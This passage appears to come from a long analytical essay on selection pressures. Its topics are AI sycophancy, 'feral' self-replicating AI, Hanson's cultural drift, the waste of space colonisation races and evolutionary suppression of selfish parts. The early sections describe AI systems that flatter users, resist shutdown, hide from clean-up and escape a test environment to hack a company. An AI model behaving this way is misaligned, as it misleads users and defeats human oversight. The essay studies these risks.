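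Boudry is right that these systems needn't want anything for themselves, but buyers can also spread a trait they didn't mean to choose. Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users. Customers rate the flatterers 4.5 stars on average and the others 4, and in each round developers copy each assistant in proportion to its rating. After ten rounds, about 76% of assistants would be flatterers, even if every customer thought they were rewarding good advice. Boudry describes current systems as sycophantic and blames the pressure to make them helpful and obedient.

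The domestication argument is therefore a better answer to Hendrycks's fear of selfish machines than to the broader fear of value erosion. The fish farm owners chose deliberately and still ruined the lake. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe people losing control of their economies and governments even if each AI system does what its user asks.

### When selfishness could follow

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one possibility, which they call "going feral". If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would probably favour those that resisted being switched off. This could begin by accident, or somebody could deliberately set up a contest for survival.

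Even then, Boudry and Friederich think intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But each machine could plan only for itself and its descendants. If several lineages competed, those whose plans produced the most growth would still spread at the expense of the others.

Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will one day reproduce in the wild, and he supports a ban on releasing systems that can. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that attempts to destroy them could make the survivors harder to catch. Suppose there are a million copies, of which 1,000 are good at hiding. Each clean-up destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that are good at hiding. After two clean-ups, about 350 copies remain, and 250 of them are good at hiding.

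Boudry expects a long contest without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. One of his readers added that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. Feral AI systems might also keep some of their docility, at least until selection had time to remove it.

The two sides disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. A reader of Boudry's later post pointed to a system running on OpenAI models that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but it did not involve the many generations of unsupervised reproduction that Boudry and Friederich have in mind. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,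 Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

### Slack in imperfect competition

Selection may have little effect if competition is weak, even with accurate copying and many generations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who despair about multipolar traps treat nearly all competition as perfect. In economics, perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and no transport costs. Prices then fall to the cost of making one more unit, and sellers have nothing to spare.

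Suppose every garment maker can produce a shirt for $20. In a perfectly competitive market, shirts sell for $20, and a maker who raises wages by $1 a shirt loses money on each one. But if his customers would pay $21 to avoid travelling to another shop, he can charge $21 and afford the raise. Mowshowitz calls this kind of room to spare "slack".

In *Perfect Competition*, Zvi agrees with Alexander that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except the thing people were competing over. Since plenty of value remains, he concludes that competition must be imperfect. As evidence, *Moloch Hasn't Won* lists many disasters that mostly haven't happened. Zvi points out that kingdoms don't reliably expand to breaking point, military budgets usually take a reasonable share of the economy, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and foragers never completely died out.

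Mowshowitz also suspects that people who give up their slack usually gain little efficiency and do it so that others will notice the sacrifice. He admits he hasn't yet justified this claim.

His list is good evidence that competition doesn't ruin everything quickly, but weaker evidence about the long run, because slack lets a generous firm survive but not keep pace with its rivals. If one garment maker spends his spare dollar on wages and another spends his on opening new shops, the second will slowly take over the market. Mowshowitz himself says that this sort of resistance won't work against AI with general human-level abilities, or against anything else that pursues a goal with enough power.

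### Lasting slack or a temporary lull

Assadi accepts that choice matters a great deal in the modern world. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. Some features of constitutions and religions also last for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete.

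But Assadi, citing a 2015 paper by Dafoe, suggests that rapid technological change may be hiding the effects of selection. An institution that works best with one set of technologies has little time to spread before new technologies change what works. Once technology stabilizes, the fittest institutions could have as long as they need to spread.

Suppose 1% of firms follow a practice that lets them grow 1% a year faster than their rivals. The practice would reach half of all firms in about 460 years. If new technology reversed the advantage every 50 years, the practice's share would instead keep moving between 1% and about 1.6%. A historian looking at the record might conclude that selection hardly mattered.

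This reply depends on technology eventually slowing relative to reproduction. Fast-copying minds could go through hundreds of generations between major inventions, unless invention sped up just as much. Selection might also come too late to matter if people had already used AI to fix their civilisation's values in place, which Assadi thinks may be possible.

Growth rates would help to distinguish lasting slack from a temporary lull in competition. Market shares are less useful, because a type that is slowly losing can keep a large majority for many generations. If firms that treat their workers well grow as fast as similar firms that don't, their slack may last. If they grow more slowly and survive only because the whole market is expanding, they will struggle when the expansion ends. Old trades whose technology has barely changed would be especially informative, because selection has had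 longer to act there.

The longest test so far of whether slack can last is the period before the industrial revolution, when technology changed slowly and most people were poor. Mowshowitz notes that people still had much of value in their lives. This is some of the best evidence that slack can last, although nobody at the time could make copies of the hardest workers.

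## The case for letting competition run

Slack lets people keep their values, which is good only if those values deserve to last. A defender of competition can doubt that they do, or argue that life under hard competition would be good anyway. Hanson has recently raised a worry almost opposite to Bostrom's, that modern societies face too little selection to keep their cultures healthy.

### Descendants with other values

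A medieval bishop with the power to set the world's values permanently would probably have outlawed religious freedom. Assadi thinks most Stone Age people would have rejected farming, without knowing what would grow out of it. Hardly anyone today wishes that the bishop or the foragers had been able to impose their choices on their descendants, so it is hard to explain why people today should impose theirs. The argument extends to artificial minds, since even Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

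Hanson adds that keeping today's values would mean giving up too much. In *On Evolved Values*, he observes that people act on a mess of habits and desires they barely understand. He expects selection to produce a plain wish for more descendants, which would be a better guide in unfamiliar surroundings. He thinks artificial minds would come to share this wish, as would whole communities or work teams that reproduce as units.

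Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. But the only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving. The civilisation might also slowly decay while it kept its old values. He claims that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of preventing the change, not that our descendants' values would be better than ours.

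He also asks altruists to suppose that people who build bridges for strangers leave fewer successors than people who don't, and asks whether civilisation is then better off with more such acts now and fewer later. Sometimes it is, because a useful invention can outlast its inventor's family. He allows that there may be conditions in which the best way to have descendants also serves other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain those conditions for long.

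Bostrom argues against the idea that fitter agents deserve the world's resources. He thinks few people would say this openly, but some may half believe it out of respect for the "natural order". He asks them to imagine a plague that kills all mammals. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good.

This objection is decisive against anyone who infers worth from fitness. It is much weaker against the argument about the bishop, which is only that unfamiliar values aren't worse for being unfamiliar. Unlike a pathogen, our descendants might have experiences and projects of their own.

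The argument about the bishop has another weakness. People approve of past changes in values partly because those changes shaped them, so their approval is weak evidence that the changes were good. If slavery had spread everywhere and its defenders had written all the books, their descendants might approve of that just as much.

It also matters how values change. Someone who gives up a prejudice after hearing a good argument may be glad to have changed, but when a faster-growing rival displaces a community, the community's members have not changed their minds. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that human cultures have varied more widely than human genes, and over periods much too short for evolution to explain. Some of that change came from argument and imitation. This history is some reason to let our descendants revise our values, but a weaker reason to let whoever multiplies fastest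 control the future.

### Poor but contented

Hanson's prediction that our distant descendants will be poor but basically happy is more plausible for uploads than for people. Poverty hurts people through hunger, illness and early death, but an upload that can pay for its hardware and power need not suffer these. It might work long hours and have few luxuries, but many scientists and musicians already work long hours by choice. Employers and lenders would also have reason to copy people who like their jobs.

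The number of lives matters too. An income of $1 trillion a year could support 10 million lawyers on $100,000 each or about 83 million uploads on $12,000 each. If an upload's life were more than 12% as good as a lawyer's, the uploads would have more total well-being. Someone who cares about average well-being would still prefer the lawyers. If the uploads' lives were even slightly worse than not existing, more of them would add to the harm.

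Hanson's contract lawyer offers some protection against that, because she agrees to a copy only if she expects its life to be worth living. But if the uploads willing to work for the least make the most copies, those with the lowest standards will end up deciding which lives are worth living. Consent is good evidence that the first copies will have lives worth living, but it becomes much weaker evidence as copying continues.

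It also isn't obvious that the winners would enjoy their work. Assadi suggests that competition might give digital minds "more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming". Either could motivate them, and an employer who saw only their output couldn't tell which one was doing so. For example, an upload that feels 10 units of pleasure when it succeeds and nothing when it fails has as much reason to try as one that feels nothing when it succeeds and 10 units of pain when it fails.

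If joy and fear were equally productive, competition would favour neither, and a rule that favoured joyful workers would sacrifice almost no output. If fear gave even a 1% advantage in growth, frightened workers could eventually take over. Joy might have the advantage instead, especially in work that needs imagination, but there are no uploaded minds to test. It is therefore reasonable to hope for a contented future, but that hope is no reason to refuse protections that would sacrifice little output.

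### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Contentment requires consciousness. A faithful copy of a person might well be conscious, but the efficient modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario might not be. Consciousness would survive competition if it is inseparable from general intelligence, but it might not if it uses resources without improving performance.

If our successors weren't conscious, the argument for legitimate succession would be undermined too. People may owe their heirs the freedom to value strange things, but software that feels nothing isn't an heir in the sense that makes the bishop's case persuasive. It would closely resemble Bostrom's plague, because it could fill the galaxy without benefiting anyone. The mistake might also be impossible to notice. Unhappy minds in a poor but conscious world could complain and perhaps change the rules, whereas unconscious software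 might keep reporting a happy inner life for as long as such reports were useful.

### Too little selection

In 2023, Hanson began to write regularly about the opposite danger, which he calls "cultural drift". His list of these posts, *My Culture Posts*, includes more than forty from 2024, and he directs readers first to *Beware Cultural Drift*, from April of that year.

Hanson starts from the view that humanity's great advantage is its ability to copy behaviour. Groups with useful customs grow and others copy them, while groups with harmful customs shrink or disappear. Nobody has to understand why a custom works. *Our Big Oops* (2025) compares this process to driving a car. A driver stays on the road only if her steering is quick and accurate enough for her speed and the number of bends. A culture likewise needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and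 within itself. Hanson thinks these conditions held until a few centuries ago.

| | About 300 years ago | Today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One dominant elite culture across the world |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Health, wealth and peace, so cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The economy doubles in less than twenty years |
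| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

To see why variety matters, suppose each of 1,000 separate villages has a 10% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom. About 100 villages fail each century, and their neighbours resettle the land. If all the villages share one culture with the same 10% chance, they have a 41% chance of all failing together within five centuries.

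Hanson thinks this doesn't affect technology and business practices, which still improve at record rates because a firm can try a new machine or accounting method by itself. He worries about norms that one person can hardly change alone, such as when people are expected to marry or how much schooling a respectable job requires. These norms may wander at random or slip back towards human nature. Hanson suggests that farming societies trained people out of many forager habits, and that wealth is now letting those habits return. He lists more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity among the likely results, along with less war, dominance, self-control, work, religion and fertility.

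Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He finds it plausible that cultural drift also explains rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, overregulated commerce and excessive spending on education and medicine. If current trends continue, he expects world population and the economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who are ultra-Orthodox Jews, would then come to dominate the world. He says these groups have been doubling every twenty years, as Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would reach 13 billion in 300 years. Hanson expects the winners to build a rich, peaceful world culture, which would then begin to drift too.

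### How strong the evidence is

Fertility is the strongest example because a culture whose members don't replace themselves will eventually shrink unless it keeps attracting outsiders. The other trends are less convincing. For example, excessive spending on medicine may be wasteful, but that doesn't show it makes a society less able to last. Mises Wire, a publisher of free-market commentary, criticizes Hanson for not defining cultural decline thoroughly.

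The projection about insular groups is also fragile. For centuries, these groups would have to maintain high birth rates and keep most of their children in the group, but fertility has been falling among religious people too. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggested that growing Amish communities might split, and that their liberal branches might become the new majority.

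*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, regards the predicted end of innovation as his weakest claim. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but the economist Charles Jones, whose paper he cites, says his own results "are not a forecast". The essay adds that innovation has been very uneven throughout history, so population alone may be a poor guide to it.

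In *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Walker interviewed two anthropologists widely regarded as co-founders of the study of cultural evolution. Boyd told him that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size than it was when villagers learned from their neighbours. He said he would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of 10 billion. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. Both could be partly right, since better institutions might slow the decline in innovation without preventing it.

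AI could also replace the missing inventors. Hanson accepts that cheap, human-level AI would let growth continue, but he doubted it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thought remained. The essay called his doubt pessimistic. But AI wouldn't necessarily stop cultural drift, because the cultures of artificial minds could drift too. Hanson thinks AIs' low wages would add to selection among cultures only if AIs were free to develop cultures independently of ours.

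The LessWrong post raises the more basic question of whom drift is a problem for. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that can't sustain itself, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost if it were replaced, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to save it from the Christians. He added that the fall of a culture as widespread as today's would do a great deal of damage.

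His answer makes sense, but it gives up the idea that descendants' values are as good as ours. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson even fears for one of his own values, truth-seeking, which he thinks people will probably abandon as innovation falls and Malthusian pressure returns. The essay replies that truth-seeking may be useful enough to survive, or that something like monasteries could preserve it.

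Keeping a culture alive can also conflict with keeping what people like about it. Hanson lists travel, leisure and democracy among the things that drift may have brought. Restoring selection might produce customs that last longer but that most people alive today would hate. Someone who fears value erosion could accept everything Hanson says about drift and still conclude that selection is a poor way to protect values.

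### What drift implies for a singleton

Hanson considers several ways to restore selection and likes none of them much. Reviving war, poverty and disease might work, but it would do terrible harm. Dividing the world into many insular groups would also help, but it would slow innovation and be hard to enforce.

He is more hopeful about letting markets run things that custom and law now control. In the interview, he blamed capitalism's short-sightedness partly on a British court ruling, which he dated to the late 1800s, against foundations that mainly reinvest their money. A foundation that earned 5% a year in an economy growing by 3% would grow from a thousandth of the economy's size to a tenth in about 240 years. With enough such foundations, the extra saving would push interest rates down. At 5% interest, a dollar in a century is worth less than a cent today, but at 1% it is worth 37 cents.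 Investors would then have more reason to maintain whatever keeps a society going. They might become more patient, but lower rates wouldn't lead them to value leisure or democracy.

If drift is a danger, a singleton that set one way of life for everyone would be especially risky, because nobody could learn from a rival that had avoided its mistakes. Moderate coordination could leave more variety, since separate blocs could agree on rules for space or weapons while keeping different customs about marriage and work. If ten blocs each had an independent 10% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom, the chance that all ten did so in the same century would be one in 10 billion.

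But the convergence Hanson describes happened without a singleton. People in separate countries copied the same elites. If the ten blocs did the same, their risks would no longer be independent. Dividing political power is therefore not enough to keep cultures varied.

A singleton with very few laws might preserve more cultural variety than today's states, by stopping large cultures from absorbing small ones. It would also have to let failing cultures shrink, since variety would not correct mistakes without selection. Letting them shrink would be hard for a democratic world government, whose voters might insist on rescuing every community in decline.

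## How much of the reachable universe a race would waste

Hanson's 1998 paper and 2008 essay do not estimate what share of the universe's resources a space race would burn. His account of who ends up at the front would hold whether the colonists burned nearly all of those resources or less than a millionth of them. The share matters to anyone deciding how much to give up for a treaty or a single authority that would prevent the race.

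### How many galaxies anyone could reach

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even light can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed this limit.

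Probes would reach fewer galaxies than light could. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, counted the bright galaxies that a probe from Earth could reach after a single push. They found 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Slow probes reach so few partly because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could get almost twice as far, and so have six or seven times as many galaxies within reach, if it stopped now and then to refuel and speed up again.

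These limits depend on dark energy, the name for whatever is driving the acceleration. The standard model of cosmology treats it as constant, but recent measurements cast some doubt on that. *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts the preference for a changing dark energy at roughly 3 to 4 standard deviations, below the 5 that physicists usually want before claiming a discovery. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the standard model's mismatch with the data mild. If dark energy changes but the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord expects roughly similar limits. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the reachable universe might have no fixed edge, and we would lose much less by waiting.

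### The price of waiting

Each year, the edge of the reachable region comes about one light year closer and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable. That is a loss of one part in 5 billion. Ord estimates that waiting 10 million years would lose about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies. The loss would rise to about 2% after 100 million years, 20% after a billion and 80% after 10 billion.

Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion.

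By the same figures, if a race would waste 1% of the reachable universe, negotiators could spend up to about 50 million years on a treaty and still lose less to the delay than the race would have wasted. The limit falls to about 5,000 years if the race would waste a millionth.

Which of these is closer depends on what the racers burn. Suppose colonists captured all of a Sun-like star's light for 1,000 years and spent it on launches. The star would radiate about 7 parts in 100 billion of its mass as energy in that time. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars turn less than 0.1% of theirs into starlight. If a patient civilisation could use black holes this way, the racers would waste about a billionth of the energy the star could provide, which is as bad as six years of delay. If starlight were the only usable energy, they would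 waste 1,000 years of a supply that lasts about 10 billion years, which is as bad as about 500 years of delay.

Both losses are tiny. To burn a large share of the universe, racers would need to consume stars much faster than stars consume themselves.

### What extra speed buys

Launching a probe of mass m at speed v takes (γ − 1)mc² of energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches the speed of light, c, γ grows without limit. The table gives energy as the amount of matter that colonists would have to convert completely into energy.

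| Speed | Matter converted per kg launched | Matter converted per kg delivered, with fuel to brake | Years to travel 1 million light years | Share of reachable galaxies within range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9c | 1.3 kg | 5.6 kg | 1,111,000 | 73% |
| 0.99c | 6.1 kg | 86 kg | 1,010,000 | 97% |
| 0.999c | 21 kg | 955 kg | 1,001,000 | 99.7% |

The braking column assumes a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light. The travel times ignore the expansion of space, and the last column assumes that probes keep up their speed.

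Sending a probe at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 11 times as much energy if the probe has to brake, and it arrives less than 1% sooner. A civilisation with no rivals would rarely want to spend the extra energy, but one in a race might. On a journey of a million light years, its probe would arrive about 9,000 years before a rival's probe travelling at 0.99c, which could decide who owns a galaxy.

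The waste depends on whether racers reach a speed beyond which more energy stops helping. Several obstacles could impose such a limit. One is braking, which is very hard with ordinary engines. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe built to slow a 30-gram payload from 0.99c would weigh about 3 kg with an antimatter rocket, but more than Jupiter with a fission rocket.

Dust is another obstacle. Sandberg compares the energy of a collision with the energy that holds the probe together. By his formula, a 2.5-microgram grain could break every chemical bond in a 30-gram diamond probe travelling faster than about 0.13c. To withstand the same grain, a probe would have to weigh about 21 kg at 0.99c and 73 kg at 0.999c. Interstellar gas would also heat the probe. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, though a long, narrow cylinder could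 go faster. Better shielding might raise all these limits, but every improvement adds mass or complexity for an ever smaller gain in time.

### Two groups that start together

Sandberg works out what happens when two groups set off from the same place at the same time. He assumes both have mature technology, can convert matter freely into energy, and can't take anything the other has already claimed.

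If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at c√(1 − f²). They reach 87% of the speed of light if half the resources become probes, and 99.5% if a tenth do.

The richer group then wins everything. Suppose one group has 10 units of resources and the other has 11, and each builds one unit of probes and aims them at the same galaxies. The richer group's probes are faster by less than 0.1% of the speed of light, and arrive about 880 years earlier for every million light years travelled.

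The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few of the best targets. If the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win, so the poorer group's best hope is secrecy. The poorer group also has a reason to leave before engines stop improving, because the richer group wins if both wait until then. But Sandberg shows that waiting for a better engine is often sensible over long distances. On a journey of a billion light years, a group could wait up to 9 million years for an engine that raised its speed from 0.99c to 0.999c without arriving any later.

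A group can also overtake a richer rival by gathering resources first. In Sandberg's example, group 1 holds 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a destination 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. Group 2 would take 361 years if it also went straight there. If it settles nearby stars first and pools the resources it finds, it can arrive in as little as 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40. Sandberg calls this a major mistake by group 1, which had enough resources to claim the nearby stars itself.

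A race would use up surprisingly little of the reachable universe. Once a group has harvested enough energy to reach the practical speed limit, more energy is of little use. The radius it needs to harvest grows only with the cube root of γ, so even a γ of 100 million, far beyond what ordinary matter could survive, would require only 464 times the radius needed for a γ of 2. Sandberg finds that one solar system's resources could launch more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at each of 10^22 stars, at about 96% of the speed of light.

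Sandberg allows two exceptions, both involving huge numbers of probes rather than very high speeds. If a route is so dangerous that almost no probe survives, colonists might launch as many as they can. If two groups have both reached the speed limit, each can improve its chances only by launching more probes, which he compares to buying lottery tickets.

### Long hops and short ones

Hanson's colonists hop from star to star, and each hop adds a generation in which selection can favour the reckless. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that most of these hops are unnecessary, because a longer trip through space mainly adds coasting time between speeding up and slowing down. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch a 15-tonne fusion-powered probe, plus a spare, to every bright galaxy reachable at 0.8c. With a payload of 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would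 take 11,400 years, still brief compared with the Sun's lifetime. Each probe that arrived would then send others directly to the stars of its new galaxy.

Colonists could therefore reach nearly every star in two or three generations. A type of colonist that grows 1% slower than its rivals in each generation would fall only 3% behind them over three generations, but more than 99.99% behind over a thousand. Hanson expects selection to produce a tendency to waste resources. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that direct launches remove this tendency and make the whole project easier to control centrally.

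That answers Hanson's argument about selection, though not his point that some colonists may want to win no matter what it takes from the start. Direct launches also depend on how much dust there is, which Armstrong and Sandberg name among the weakest parts of their design. They estimate that about 31 probes must set out at 0.99c for one to reach the furthest galaxies. This number rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. If the grains were ten times as dense, colonists would need about 700 trillion probes for each of those galaxies, but only about 31 per hop if they split the journey into ten equal hops. Dusty space would therefore push colonists towards the many short hops of Hanson's model.

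*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that racers probably wouldn't let their probes drift for millions of years. A probe could gather gas and dust on the way, copy itself and arrive as a swarm that settled a whole galaxy at once. Even if the swarm left home 10,000 years after an ordinary probe, it could claim most of a galaxy 100,000 light years across while the ordinary probe's descendants were still spreading out from their first star. But to use matter in flight, a swarm must bring it up to its own speed and throw other matter backwards. According to the post, competing swarms would probably burn a large share of the reachable universe this way, perhaps most of it.

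A reader objected that a straight course at 0.99c would beat a faster one that detoured between sources of fuel. A detour that makes the journey 1% longer cancels the gain from 0.99c to 0.999c. The post's author agreed that sideways movement matters a lot at such speeds, but thought there might be enough gas and dark matter along the direct path. Nobody knows how to use dark matter as fuel, and the gas between galaxies is extremely thin, so collecting fuel along the way is the most speculative of the routes to a large loss.

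### A contest for one galaxy

In a 2026 exchange with Greenblatt, Dai described a simple contest that shows how a race could burn a lot even if nobody wanted it to. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends part of what they own, and each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to their share of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

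If neither player spent anything and they agreed to split the new galaxy, each would have a whole galaxy. But if B spends only a thousandth of a galaxy, A can take 99% of the new one by spending a tenth. Each player stops increasing its spending when spending slightly more would win no more than the extra amount spent. For A, this happens when b/(a + b)² = 1, where a and b are the amounts A and B spend. The players are identical, so a = b, and each spends 0.25 of a galaxy.

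Together they burn half of the first galaxy, and each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. A player who cut spending to 0.2 would end up with 0.744, and one who raised it to 0.3 would end up with 0.745.

Dai's result depends on his assumption that spending twice as much doubles a player's odds. To relax it, let n equal players share the first galaxy, and let each player's chance of winning be proportional to spending raised to the power r. The number r measures how strongly extra spending improves the odds. The same reasoning gives

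share of the first galaxy burned = r(n − 1)/n

as long as this comes to no more than 100%. Dai's contest is the case where n = 2 and r = 1.

| | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| r = 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| r = 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.99% |

With two players and r = 1, a player who doubles their spending raises their chance of winning from 50% to 67%. With r = 0.01, the chance rises to only 50.2%, so players spend little. Adding players increases the waste, but the wasted share never exceeds r.

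The amount wasted also depends on the number of hops. Suppose two players with r = 1 own one galaxy between them and want 1,023 others. If they can launch at all of them directly, the prize is so large that they burn everything they have, but that is only one galaxy, less than 0.1% of the total. Now suppose they can reach only as many new galaxies at a time as they have already settled, so they race for 1, then 2, then 4, up to 512. If they treat each race separately, they burn half the value of every prize. After ten races they have burned the equivalent of 511.5 galaxies, about half of the total.

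### Where Greenblatt and Dai disagree

Greenblatt expects r to be very small. As he understands it, a tiny fraction of available resources could send an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed, so burning more would win hardly anything. He says he isn't very confident and hasn't studied the question seriously.

Dai accepts that at some point extra speed stops giving a meaningful advantage. But he thinks racers could then spend their resources on more colony ships and warships to escort them. He also doubts that everyone could launch straight across the universe. If they couldn't, but could burn a star quickly, colonies in settled regions would keep finding new galaxies at the edge of their range that were worth burning their own stars to win.

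Sandberg's calculations support Greenblatt more on speed than on the number of probes. If two groups' probes travel equally fast and luck decides which arrives first, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the probes, as in Dai's contest with r = 1.

Knowing a few physical facts would make it much easier to estimate how much of the reachable universe a race would waste. From the density of large dust grains, we could work out how far a probe can go in one hop, and so how many times colonists would have to race. If we knew more about shielding and braking, we could work out how few resources everyone would need to reach the speed limit.

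The amount wasted also depends on how fast a colony can turn a star into usable energy. Colonists who had only starlight would have to move on after using a minute fraction of each star. Dai suggests that they might instead feed matter to small black holes, which would convert it into radiation. Such technology would let a patient civilisation do more with a star, but it would also let an impatient one burn the star before its rivals arrived.

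Sandberg assumes that latecomers can't take a system from whoever got there first, because the owner could destroy the resources instead of surrendering them, leaving the invader with a loss. This deterrent works only once the owner controls the system. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines could take Mercury apart and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in about 31 years. A colony with an 880-year head start would have plenty of time to do something similar and prepare its defences, but one with a one-day head start would not. As rivals approach the same speed limit, their arrival times get closer together, so extra speed matters less but extra warships may matter more.

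For now, there is a fairly strong case that racing for speed alone would waste little. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for fleets and wars, so a large loss remains possible.

### Resources that owners use too early

Even a race that burned little fuel could do damage by pushing civilisations to use their resources too early. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling as it expands. A civilisation that waited over a trillion years before doing most of its computing might therefore get vastly more computation from the same energy. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10^30. Ord treats such figures as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether a computer could work reliably at such low temperatures, and he cites a paper that questions the benefit of waiting.

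If the benefit is anywhere near that large, secure ownership matters much more than the fuel a race burns. If a race burned 1% of a galaxy and the owners of the other 99% used it all immediately for fear of theft, nearly all of the galaxy's potential value would be lost. Sandberg similarly concludes that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to massive losses once colonists were too far apart to coordinate, though he doesn't think large-scale settlement would waste significant resources on speed.

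### If other civilisations are expanding too

Waiting would lose us more territory if we had alien rivals. Suppose there are expanding civilisations a billion light years away on every side, all setting out when we do and travelling at nearly the speed of light. We would meet them halfway, about 500 million light years from home. If we left a year late, those borders would be half a light year closer, and we would lose one part in 330 million of our territory. This is roughly 15 times the loss from the same delay in an empty universe. The aliens would gain what we lost, so how bad that would be depends on what they did with it. If civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of space will separate them before they meet.

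Extra spending might not move the borders much. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post about humanity's future under superintelligent AI, predicts that civilisations will finish developing their technology long before they meet. Neither side would then have better machines, and the outcome would depend on their ability to claim territory. If both had also reached the same speed limit, their starting times and positions would largely decide who arrived first, and r would be small. But r could still be large if they fought over the border.

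Civilisations also couldn't make a treaty with aliens before the race began. Ord points out that light from a civilisation's first expansion has only a small head start on its probes. If colonists set out towards us from a billion light years away at 0.99c, we would first see them about 10 million years before they arrived, and by then they would have covered 99% of the distance. Armstrong and Sandberg suspect that even peaceful civilisations could expand because they were uncertain about each other's intentions. Each might be happy to leave the universe empty, but it couldn't know that the others felt the same way, and claiming galaxies first would take few resources.

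An agreement on Earth could still keep humans from wasting resources racing one another. But if it also slowed their expansion, they would lose territory to any aliens who had not slowed down, and they would not know whether such aliens existed until it was nearly too late to respond.

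## Whether competition inside a larger whole can be suppressed: evidence from evolution

Any agreement or authority that stopped a wasteful race would have to keep restraining its members for as long as the danger lasted. Evolution has produced similar restraint on a very large scale. The trillions of cells in a human body descend from organisms that lived and reproduced alone, yet for decades nearly all of them divide only when the body needs more cells.

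In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The origin of many-celled bodies is one example. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry grouped such events together in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, but their definition also covered new ways of passing on information, such as language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains that a leading approach now counts only events that create a new unit of selection.

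The standard examples in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* are the many-celled body, the insect colony and the complex cell, which began when one microbe engulfed another. Many biologists add the chromosome, which joined genes that had once copied themselves separately. In each case, a part can still gain by reproducing at the expense of the whole. In 2015, Stuart West and colleagues listed negligible conflict within the group as a requirement for a major transition.

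### Genes and cells

Animals have two copies of most genes and pass on one of them in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance. If one copy got into 90% of a carrier's eggs or sperm instead, it would be passed on 1.8 times as often as usual, so it could spread even if its carriers had 40% fewer offspring. While rare, it would become 8% more common each generation, because 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08.

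Biologists call such a gene selfish, although it has no intentions. The thousands of other genes in the same body would lose offspring too, but would not get the extra copies. A mutation in any of them that made meiosis fair again would therefore tend to spread. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this to a parliament of genes, in which the majority suppresses a member that harms the rest.

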